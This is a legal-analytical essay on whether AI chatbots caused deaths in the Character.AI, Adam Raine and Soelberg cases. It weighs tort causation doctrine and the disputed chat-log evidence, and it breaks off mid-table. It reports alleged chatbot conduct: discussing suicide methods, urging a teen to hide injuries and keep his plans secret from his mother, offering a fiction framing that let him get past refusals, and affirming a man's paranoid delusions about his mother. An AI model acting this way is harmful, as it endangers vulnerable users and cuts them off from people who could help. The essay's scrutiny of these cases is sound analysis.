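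A safer reply in the final exchange would have had only moments to work, and Setzer may already have decided to die when he opened the app. Alerting his parents after the earlier conversation about suicide would have had a better chance of preventing his death. They were already looking for the cause of his troubles, and they could have told the therapist and removed the gun from the house. The gun was probably a but-for cause of the death, but the chatbot could be one as well.

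### The traditional rule on suicide

Even if Garcia had proved all this, the company could have invoked the traditional rule that suicide is a superseding cause, which rests on the idea that the person freely chose to die.

In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, Justice Whitener (2026) recounts how the Supreme Court of Washington applied the rule in 1930. A taxi had severely injured Harvey Arsnow, who died by suicide shortly after the trial of his claim ended without a verdict. His widow sued, arguing that the injuries had led to his death. The court held that the taxi company could be liable for the death only if he had acted in delirium or frenzy, or on an uncontrollable impulse that came from his injuries. She could not prove that, so the court did not hold the company liable for his death, though the crash may well have been a but-for cause of it.

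The Arsnow decision included an exception for a defendant who causes the mental state in which a person dies by suicide. Under a similar rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a careless defendant is liable if he causes a person's "delirium or insanity" and that condition prevents the person from understanding the act or resisting the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court went further for deliberate harm. The family of a man who had died by suicide alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated him. The court held that people who intend to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the victim knew what he was doing. It still required an uncontrollable impulse if the defendant was merely careless.

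Garcia's allegation that Character.AI caused her son's depression fits this exception in part. Proving that he acted on an uncontrollable impulse would have been harder. By her account, Sewell spent his last weekend watching television and seemed to be taking the loss of his phone well, which a defense lawyer would have presented as evidence of self-control.

A second exception covers defendants with a special duty of care, such as a hospital or jail that has custody of the person. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California refused to extend that duty to pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man. It held that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to refer such a person to a professional. It also considered the link between the pastors' conduct and his death tenuous, partly because several doctors had seen him in his last weeks. A chatbot that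 a teenager confides in is closer to the pastors than to a hospital. But Sewell also used a character labeled a "licensed CBT (cognitive behavioral therapy) therapist", and a company that offers such a character would have trouble arguing that nobody should expect professional care from it. The California decisions did not bind the Florida court, but they matter to the coordinated suits against OpenAI in California.

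A third exception applies when suicide is the very risk the defendant should have guarded against. In 1971 a Washington appeal court let a patient sue a hospital over injuries from a suicide attempt because the hospital already knew he was at risk. The 2010 edition of the *Restatement* states the general rule that a defendant is liable for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. If a company is careless because its chatbot might lead distressed children to suicide, it cannot treat a child's suicide as an unrelated event. The dispute is then over whether the company had a duty to guard against suicide at all.

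Justice Mungia, concurring in the Amazon case, wanted to abolish the traditional rule that suicide is always a superseding cause. The rule dates from a time when any fault by the injured person defeated the whole claim, but in 1973 Washington adopted comparative fault, which lets a jury divide responsibility in percentages. Mungia also argued that suicide is never voluntary in the legal sense because people choose it under the duress of overwhelming pain. That may be right, but a family would still have to prove factual cause, because the argument does not establish who or what caused the pain. Justice Gordon McCloud agreed that the rule should go but objected to replacing "always" with "never", and would have a jury decide in each case. That is the better approach because people who die by suicide differ so much in how far anyone else influenced them.

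### A song, a girlfriend and a retailer

Before chatbots, families had blamed other words and products for suicides. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a troubled 19-year-old sued the musician Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their son listened to Osbourne's songs, including "Suicide Solution", and killed himself. A California appeal court held that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the suit, and that the defendants had no duty to prevent the death.

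The court distinguished an earlier case in which a radio station was liable for a fatal crash. The station had broadcast the location of a disc jockey who was handing out prizes, and teenagers raced across Los Angeles to reach him. The station had urged its listeners on as events unfolded, whereas Osbourne had recorded his songs years before and was not interacting with any particular listener. That reasoning helps plaintiffs in chatbot cases, because a chatbot answers one user at a time and adapts to what that user has just written.

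In 2014, Michelle Carter, aged 17, urged her 18-year-old boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself. She was convicted of involuntary manslaughter in the Massachusetts case *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Roy had stopped partway through the attempt, and the judge reasoned that this broke the chain of causation from what had come before. He convicted Carter mainly because she then told Roy by telephone to go on and called nobody for help, rather than because of her many text messages. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

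Roy had already turned back when Carter intervened, which gave the judge unusually good evidence of what he would have done without her. The phone call was not recorded, so the prosecution relied on what Carter later wrote to a friend. Chatbot cases usually have a record of the conversation but may lack evidence of how it affected the user. Nothing comparable to Roy's hesitation is known about Sewell's last minutes.

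In the third group of cases, families in Washington State and elsewhere are suing Amazon for selling a poisonous chemical to people who used it to die by suicide. Halverson (2026) reported in The Seattle Times that relatives of 28 people had brought at least ten suits since 2022. The families allege that Amazon knew of such deaths by 2018, kept selling the chemical without restriction, and automatically recommended other products that would help in a suicide.

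Amazon won at first. As the law firm Dechert (2024) explains, a federal judge concluded that a missing warning could not have caused the deaths, because the buyers had chosen the product for its known danger. A state appeal court dismissed similar claims because suicide broke the causal chain. On 19 February 2026 the Supreme Court of Washington unanimously reversed the state ruling, holding that suicide is not, as a matter of law, a superseding cause that defeats these claims. Whitener's majority opinion did not overrule the Arsnow rule but found that it did not control the case.

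In the latest ruling, *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges revived the claims of two more families on 12 March. One of the dead, Kristine Jónsson, had allegedly rejected other methods because she feared pain. The judges held that a jury could consider whether a warning that the method she used was also painful would have dissuaded her. Her reported reasoning is some evidence that such a warning could have changed her mind.

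The ruling is not a precedent. The judges expressed "no view on the underlying claims' ultimate viability" and left for trial whether Amazon had a duty to warn and whether it broke that duty. The families' lawyers, C.A. Goldberg (2026), nevertheless announced that the court had ruled that Amazon owes a duty not to sell suicide kits.

| | Osbourne's songs | Carter's messages | Amazon's sales, as alleged | Character.AI, as alleged |
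|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the individual | None | Constant | Automated recommendations | Constant |
| Warning signs | None from this listener | Roy told her | Reports of earlier deaths | Sewell told the chatbot |
| Physical means | Not supplied | Not supplied | Supplied | Not supplied |
| Outcome | Suit barred | Conviction | Suits may proceed | Settlement |

A chatbot resembles Carter in the way it converses. But Carter knew that Roy was in danger when she told him to go on, and software has no state of mind that a court could judge in the same way. The fault has to lie in how the company designed and released the product, which makes the claim more like the one against Amazon. The two claims differ on factual cause, because nobody disputes that the chemical killed the people who took it, whereas a chatbot can contribute only by affecting what a user thinks and does.

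### What the judge decided in May 2025

Character Technologies and the other defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit without a trial. In an order dated 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the others proceed against the company, its founders and Google.

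On a motion to dismiss, a federal judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they make a plausible legal claim. Conway heard no witnesses and weighed no evidence about Sewell's state of mind. Washington's courts are even more generous to plaintiffs, dismissing a case only if no facts, including hypothetical ones, could justify recovery. The favorable rulings in both states therefore establish that the families could try to prove their cases.

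Judge Conway dealt with suicide mainly as a question of duty. In Florida, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, but Conway found a duty because the defendants had released the app and so created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She did not discuss whether the suicide was a superseding cause, so the company could still have raised that defense later.

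The order discusses proximate cause chiefly in a short passage on failure to warn. The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged a history of monitoring her son's technology or reading software warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring such an allegation. She found it sufficient for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the danger. Whether Garcia could have done so was a matter for trial.

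Another part of the ruling could have made causation harder to prove. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks or humanlike mannerisms, and not for claims that arose from the ideas or expressions in it. The chatbot's last messages, the most quoted evidence in the case, are expressions, so for her product claims Garcia might have had to prove that her son would have lived if the app had checked his age or the characters had seemed less human. Conway thought the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point, since a chatbot's humanlike mannerisms consist largely of words.

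The claims against Google depended on a longer causal chain. Garcia alleged that the model was first built at Google and that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's computing services. That would make Google's help a but-for cause of every conversation on the app, including the harmless ones. Conway let these claims proceed partly because Garcia also alleged that Google knew of the dangers through its own research.

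The defendants also argued that the chatbot's output was speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The free-speech group FIRE notes on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

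### The settlement and what people made of it

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the parties had agreed to settle. Reuters reported that the terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had also agreed "in principle" to settle several other families' suits.

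A settlement is poor evidence of what caused a death, because a company can have good reason to pay even if it expects to win. If a company sees a 20% chance of losing $50 million at trial and expects to spend $5 million on its defense, going to trial would cost it $15 million on average. Any smaller settlement saves it money, even before counting the bad publicity. A family may also accept less than it thinks it deserves in order to avoid years of litigation.

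Garcia's supporters began citing the case as proof long before it settled. On the day the May ruling became public, her lawyer Meetali Jain said in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology that the judge had recognized a mother's right to hold companies accountable for "marketing a defective product that led to her child's death". Conway had not found that the product was defective or that it led to the death. The case page of Jain's organization, the Tech Justice Law Project, is more careful. It presents the claim that the suicide was a predictable result of the defendants' conduct as an argument from the complaint.

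The Center for Humane Technology, which helped with the suit and studied the app's design, claims in its *Litigation Case Study* that its research "demonstrated" that Sewell's experience was not a one-off. Such research can reveal that a product is dangerous. In tests for Garcia's complaint, for example, a character called Mental Health Helper assured a user registered as a 13-year-old that it was a real person. But such tests cannot establish how many other children were harmed, or what would have happened to Sewell on a safer app.

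Critics of the ruling also drew large conclusions from it. Goldman called it "extremely dangerous" for the whole AI industry, though he expected much of it to look different once the court had evidence to consider. FIRE described the suit as the kind of claim that free-speech law has barred for decades. The older decisions support that legal argument, but they are not evidence that Character.AI played no part in Sewell's death, because they can protect a speaker even when the words contributed to a suicide.

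## The death of Adam Raine and two readings of one chat log

In the Setzer case, the public saw the messages almost entirely through his mother's complaints, but after Adam Raine's death, the family and the company both argued from the same chat log. Adam, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after using ChatGPT regularly for about seven months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The Independent reported that they had spent ten days reading thousands of his messages. His father's conclusion closely followed the wording of the legal but-for test: "He would be here but for ChatGPT. I 100 percent believe that."

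### From homework to the last night

The fullest public account is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. The details below are the family's allegations, supported by quotations from the log.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Late that autumn he told it that he felt lonely and anxious and that his grandmother and his dog had recently died. He also wrote that he lived for his family. In December he said he found it calming to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".

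From January, ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with Adam. On 10 March he wrote that he often fantasized about killing himself but held on to a little hope. Between 22 March and 4 April he told ChatGPT about three suicide attempts and then an episode of self-harm, which his parents count as a fourth attempt. After one attempt he asked whether anyone would notice his injury, and ChatGPT suggested clothing that would hide it. On 27 March ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother about his pain. When he said he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to.

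On 6 April, ChatGPT called Adam's description of how he wanted to die "darkly poetic". Early on 10 April, it told him he did not owe his parents survival and offered to help him write them a letter. About a day later, he sent it a photograph of his preparations. ChatGPT commented on them in technical terms, and continued after he told it what they were for. His mother found him dead a few hours later.

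### The complaint and the answer

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025 and filed the transcripts under seal, so the public knows its answer mainly through press reports. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's central claim, that a full reading of the chat history shows the death was "not caused by ChatGPT".

| Subject | What the family alleges | What OpenAI answers |
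|---|---|---|
| Adam's state of mind | ChatGPT validated his despair and deepened it | He had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT |
| Getting help | ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother | ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times |
| Other people | ChatGPT displaced his family and friends | He told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people who ignored him |
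| Practical information | ChatGPT supplied it and commented on his preparations | He also got it from at least one other AI platform and a website |
| Safeguards | OpenAI weakened them to keep users engaged | He evaded them and broke the terms of use |

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. The family's lawyers concede that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam crisis resources, and they quote him as saying that he had been suicidal since about age 11. The New York Times reported that his father saw messages pointing to a help line "again and again" in the log. Much of the dispute is about how much these facts matter.

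In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. The amended complaint partly supports that objection. Its opening pages end Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT telling him that his wish to die was "yours to own". A longer version, thirty pages later, shows that ChatGPT continued with "But before you lean into anything final" and asked him to talk. The full reply is still unsafe, but it is a muddled attempt to keep him talking rather than an endorsement of suicide. Elsewhere the family's lawyers quote Adam's requests in full but reduce ChatGPT's refusal to a bracketed note that it "initially resists".

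OpenAI's version was equally hard to check while the transcripts were sealed. In December 2025 the company said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

### What the numbers count

The family's lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, six times as many. The difference does not show that ChatGPT encouraged him, because a chatbot usually writes much longer messages than its user, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline adds to the total just as a dangerous one does. If each of OpenAI's 100 referrals contained the word "suicide", the family's count for ChatGPT includes all of them.

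OpenAI's figure has a similar weakness. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) says the figure covers directions to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", so a suggestion to talk to a relative would count. Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide* restated it as hotline information given more than 100 times, which is a stronger claim. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own Life* reports that The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in account data that the family's lawyers supplied. The two totals may both be right, since a warning against suicide is a narrower category than a direction to seek help.

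Neither total means much unless we know how long and how heavily Adam used ChatGPT. Silberling (2025), in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, reports that OpenAI's figure covers roughly nine months of use, which works out at about one referral every two or three days. Adam's family says he sent more than 300 messages in a single day during his final weeks.

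A better denominator is the number of messages that called for a referral. The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely a message is to contain harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If 100 referrals each answered a different flagged message, 27% of the flagged messages received one. The software was more than 50% confident about 181 messages, and 100 referrals would cover 55% of these. It was more than 90% confident about 23 messages, all of which could have received a referral. OpenAI's total is therefore consistent with ChatGPT responding to most of the clearest warnings or to few of them.

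The flags are stronger evidence than the word counts because they bear on what the company could have noticed, but what they show depends on when the software produced them. The family's lawyers describe the scores as records that OpenAI made in real time, but OpenAI also offers its moderation software to outside developers, who can run it on any saved text. Scores from March 2025 would show that the company detected the danger, whereas scores produced after Adam's death would show only that it could have. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had found the 377 flags, without attributing the number to the family.

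The lawyers also point to a rise in flagged messages, from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Over roughly the same period, Adam's daily use rose from under an hour to nearly four hours. Flags per hour of use may therefore have only doubled or tripled, which is still worrying but a smaller increase than the one in the weekly totals.

Even perfect counts would be weak evidence about cause, since a single reply at the wrong moment can matter more than a hundred good ones. Neither total includes what Adam did after each referral, which is the most useful thing to know about it.

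### Encouragement and secrecy

In the Carter case, the judge could rely on Conrad Roy's decision to stop partway through his attempt. Adam's log contains similar evidence of hesitation. He wrote that he wanted someone to find the sign and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him to make their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". If he followed that request, the chatbot removed a chance of rescue he had thought of himself. This is the family's strongest evidence of causation, and OpenAI does not rebut it by counting referrals.

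There is also evidence that he did not always follow ChatGPT's suggestions. Three days earlier, after it advised him on hiding his injury, he leaned in towards his mother so that she would see it. By his account, she said nothing. ChatGPT then told him that this felt like confirmation of his worst fears, and that he was not invisible to it. That reply may have discouraged him from seeking help again.

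Some of the quoted replies do not support the family's description of them. The family's lawyers introduce the exchange of 10 March as "guidance and encouragement", but in it ChatGPT told Adam that he was describing active suicidal thoughts and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. A counselor might have said the same, but would also have had to act on what Adam disclosed.

### Earlier illness and other sources

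Adam's history makes it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT. It does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death, since his history and the chatbot may both have been necessary.

His history also doesn't explain the timing. If he had been suicidal since he was about 11, he had had such thoughts for about five years, yet the attempts his parents describe all took place in his last three weeks. Something had probably changed. It may have been his growing reliance on ChatGPT, but he had also suffered two bereavements, lost his place on the school basketball team and moved to online schooling as a bowel condition grew worse. Medical and school records could show whether he was already deteriorating before he began to confide in ChatGPT, and whether he had made earlier attempts.

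OpenAI's evidence that Raine had a history of suicidal thoughts comes largely from what he told ChatGPT. The company asks the court to believe him when he wrote that he had long been suicidal and that people had ignored him, but not when he wrote that his questions were for a fictional character. This is reasonable, because people lie to get around a refusal and have less reason to invent such a history. But both sides still need evidence from outside the log.

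The argument about other sources is strong against one part of the family's case. If Adam had already found the same practical information on a website, ChatGPT may have added nothing to what he knew. The company would need to show what he read elsewhere and when, because a website he visited in April cannot explain an attempt in March. The argument also would not rebut the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged secrecy, unless the other AI platform did so too.

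### Is "misuse" about cause or fault?

In its answer, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI attributed the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The company pointed out that its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from using it for self-harm. The terms also included an instruction not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a sole source of truth.

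OpenAI's argument that Adam misused ChatGPT is hard to reconcile, as an argument about factual cause, with its claim that ChatGPT did not cause his death. His misuse could have contributed to his death only if the chatbot contributed too. Defendants may plead alternatives, so OpenAI can argue both that ChatGPT played no part and that, if it did, Adam was at fault. But the second argument is about who should bear responsibility, which a jury could divide in percentages, and it cannot support the first.

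The word "unforeseeable" concerns scope of liability. Calling this use unforeseeable is difficult for OpenAI because it had written instructions for it. In February 2025, the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, covered how ChatGPT should respond to people with suicidal thoughts.

The clause about sole sources of truth is barely relevant to the case. The family alleges that the chatbot encouraged Adam and gave him dangerous help, and neither allegation depends on Adam having believed something false.

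His claim to be writing fiction matters more. On 21 March ChatGPT resisted a question and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and it answered. The safeguard worked at first, and then he got around it. But the family alleges that ChatGPT had just suggested the excuse by offering to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". If so, OpenAI is more to blame for the evasion. The excuse also cannot explain ChatGPT's response on the last night, when Adam told it the truth and it replied that he did not have to "sugarcoat it".

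### Safeguards that weaken

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a blog post that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. In long ones, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer it should have withheld.

The family's lawyers also cite test results from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The second set of tests may have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a score of 73.5% is poor protection against a persistent user. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the safeguards would have about a 5%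 chance (0.735^10) of holding through ten attempts.

These results show that the product could fail in the way the family describes, but not that the length of Adam's conversations caused the failures in them. The family rejects that explanation as a "distraction" and alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. The family's lawyers blame OpenAI's decision to drop an earlier rule, which they say required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm.

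They overstate that rule. The 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A boy who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for such content. The rule should have kept ChatGPT from giving Adam practical information, but it might not have kept the chatbot from becoming his confidant.

OpenAI replaced the rule in May 2024, four months before Adam's regular use began, so the log has no period under the old rule to compare against. The lawyers put more weight on a revision of 12 February 2025, which moved suicide and self-harm from a list of prohibited content to a section on taking "extra care". They write that his use "skyrocketed" afterwards, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. This is weak evidence that the revision caused the increase, because he was also getting worse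 over those months. OpenAI could test the claim with data from its other users. If the revision drew distressed users into longer conversations, their use should also have risen around then.

### Three ways it might have gone differently

Matthew Raine's claim compares what happened with a world in which his son had no chatbot. In that world, Adam would probably still have been unhappy, and he might have turned to the website or to his brother, with whom he said he was close. The public evidence is too thin to choose between these possibilities with confidence. Records from before September 2024, his browsing history and his messages to friends would help to show how he had coped until then. As with any claim of defective design, the family also has to show that a safer ChatGPT would have prevented his death.

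One safer version of ChatGPT would have ended the conversation. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family wants ChatGPT to do this automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could easily have done so, since ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books. Those refusals show that ending the conversation was feasible, which matters in deciding whether OpenAI was at fault, but they don't show that it would have saved Adam.

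The best evidence of whether ending the conversation would have helped would be his behavior after each refusal in the log. On 21 March he reworded his question at once. If he usually did that, closing one conversation while letting him open another would have achieved little. If he sometimes stopped for the night, ending the conversation might have helped him get through a crisis. Ending it on the last night, when he had already made his preparations, would have been less likely to help than ending it before the attempts in March. Ending the conversation could also have done harm by cutting off someone who felt that nobody else was listening. OpenAI's instructions told ChatGPT never to "change or quit the conversation", and a group of clinicians proposed in September 2025 that it should immediately refer suicidal users to people instead.

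Alerting Adam's parents would have had the best chance of preventing his death. He lived with them, had told ChatGPT that no one else knew of his attempts, and had wanted his mother to notice. ChatGPT had also stored his age, 16. An alert after the first attempt would have given his parents almost three weeks to find treatment and make the house safer.

OpenAI could reply that the family already knew something was wrong, since Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health on 27 March. But news of a suicide attempt is far more specific than a difficult talk. Testimony about how the family responded to earlier signs and how quickly Adam could have seen a doctor would help show whether an alert would have been enough.

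The moderation software reportedly gave the last photograph a self-harm score of 0%, so an alert based on that image alone would not have gone off. Adam's written messages had given warning much earlier. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes notifications that parents now receive through parental controls, which the company introduced in September 2025. Parents have to turn these on, and a family that thought of ChatGPT as a homework tool might not have done so. Data on what happens after such alerts would be better evidence than either side's intuition.

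Adam had told ChatGPT that he intended to die on 1 August, and on the last night he wrote that he was "practicing". If ChatGPT's replies that night helped bring his death forward to April, they hastened it and so caused it, even if he would otherwise have carried out his plan in August. They would also have taken away months in which someone might have discovered the plan.

### What a chat log leaves out

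A chat log is unusually good evidence of what a chatbot wrote and when, and the order of events can rule out some explanations. It cannot show how Adam read a reply, whether he believed it, or what he did after he put down the phone. The log's only record of the scene with his mother is the description he gave ChatGPT minutes later, when he was in despair. She may not have seen the injury, or may have seen it and not understood.

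The log records everything he told ChatGPT and almost nothing he told other people or other programs, so ChatGPT will look like the center of his life to anyone who reads only the log. His parents found the log because they searched his devices. Matthew Raine argued in his written answers to the United States Senate, *Questions for the Record* (2025), that companies should not be able to "hide behind fine print" to conceal evidence of harm to children. Access to more logs would also help researchers, although they would need to compare the logs of people who died with those of similar people who recovered.

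Systematic coding would improve on word counts. Two or more readers who did not know how a conversation had ended could label each reply as a referral, a refusal, encouragement or practical help, and check how often they agreed. They could then see whether the user's next messages showed more or less danger after each kind of reply. Even this would not establish cause, because a chatbot may make referrals most often when the user is already in the most danger, which would make referrals look harmful.

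Experts could also replay a log by giving a different chatbot the conversation up to a chosen message and comparing its reply with the original. This can show what a safer product would have written. After the first changed reply, the log no longer applies, because the user would have answered something else. A simulation can continue the conversation past that reply, but only with invented user messages. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had begun to simulate extended conversations about mental health.

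### The coordinated cases in California

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT, including the Raines', on 3 February 2026. The proceeding is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, or JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused the cases until a judge took charge of them.

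By 1 December 2026, that judge was Ethan Schulman and there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one week in October, private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against OpenAI and state attorneys general filed eight, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

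A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the court agrees, the family's strict product liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness, would fail, but their negligence claims would remain. The family would have to prove causation under either theory. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's failure to warn them about it were each a substantial factor in Adam's death. OpenAI can still argue that his suicide was a superseding cause.

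The coordinated proceeding can settle questions the cases share, such as what OpenAI knew about its safeguards, but each family still needs evidence about the person who died. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions with ChatGPT and believes these ideas led his son to think he was bound to suffer. Mathias had been reading about a Stoic philosopher, so some of that vocabulary would be expected. Because he died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, his case may require comparing ChatGPT with a different safer chatbot than Adam's case does. As of early December 2026, no judge in the coordinated proceeding is known to have ruled on causation or set a trial date.

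## The killing of Suzanne Adams and the evidence on chatbots and delusions

Adam Raine's parents found his chat log after his death, but Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, made parts of his own public. In the months before he died, he posted hours of videos of himself scrolling through conversations with ChatGPT. In early August 2025 he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the house they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. She was 83 and, according to her estate, had never used ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the estate's suit as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide.

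The fullest account of Soelberg's life is The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025), which draws on nearly 23 hours of his videos, 72 pages of police reports and interviews with people who knew him. He divorced in 2018 and moved in with his mother. Police reports from late 2018 on describe alcoholism, suicide threats and suicide attempts, including one in 2019. He had been out of work since 2021. Police arrested him for drunk driving in February 2025, and in March someone reported him for screaming in public. Adams had told friends she wanted him to move out. A week before the killing, she answered "Not good at all" when one of them asked about him.

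### What ChatGPT told him

Soelberg's conversations became increasingly delusional in May 2025. He asked for help finding signs that someone had tapped his phone, and ChatGPT told him he was right to feel watched. In July he became suspicious of the packaging on a bottle of vodka and asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy. It replied that he was not, and that the bottle fitted a "covert, plausible-deniability style kill attempt".

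Several of ChatGPT's replies concerned his mother. When he claimed that she and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, it said it believed him. After she got angry with him for switching off a printer they shared, it suggested she was behaving like someone "protecting a surveillance asset". It also claimed to find symbols representing her and a demon on a receipt for Chinese food.

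Soelberg asked ChatGPT for a clinical assessment and explained in a video that he wanted an objective third party's opinion. ChatGPT put his risk of delusion "near zero". This request and his question about the vodka are the best evidence that different replies might have helped, because they suggest he still had some doubt. But in December 2024 he had told an old friend, Mike Schmitt, that he had a connection to the divine. Schmitt said he couldn't accept that, and Soelberg ended the friendship. He might also have stopped using a skeptical chatbot, or looked for a more agreeable one.

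OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. In the public videos, the newspaper found that ChatGPT had suggested he contact emergency services about the supposed poisoning. He might have seen a doctor if he had followed that suggestion, but it also treated the poisoning as real. Counting referrals, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, would include the suggestion as a safeguard that worked.

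The videos are a biased sample, because Soelberg presumably filmed the replies that impressed him. They may exaggerate how often ChatGPT agreed with him or leave out its worst answers. In a complaint quoted in Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions*, Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to produce the complete log, citing confidentiality. Collins and colleagues report that the public chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself.

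### One suit for each estate

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in state court in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. Its suit is now one of the coordinated California cases. On 29 December Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Both estates allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

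Lyons claims in her complaint that the deaths "would not have occurred but for Mr. Soelberg's 'relationship' with ChatGPT", as quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. She also describes him as "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world that ChatGPT allegedly built. These statements are compatible because the deaths may have required both his illness and the chatbot.

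In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's suit or pause it while the state case went ahead. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court stand aside in exceptional circumstances when a state court is handling substantially the same dispute. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

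His reasons bear on causation. As quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging delusions and self-harm. OpenAI might also have known of one risk but not the other, which matters to the failure-to-warn claims.

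Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death, whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or even whether Lyons had stated a valid claim. Lyons's lawyers list the result on their case page as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but easy to mistake for a ruling on the merits. On the same page, they state as fact that ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" Soelberg to kill his mother and himself. The public chats don't support so direct a claim, although the full log might.

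### Four claims about a delusion

When people say that a chatbot "caused" a delusion, they may mean any of four things, and each predicts a different order of events.

| Claim | What it predicts about timing |
|---|---|
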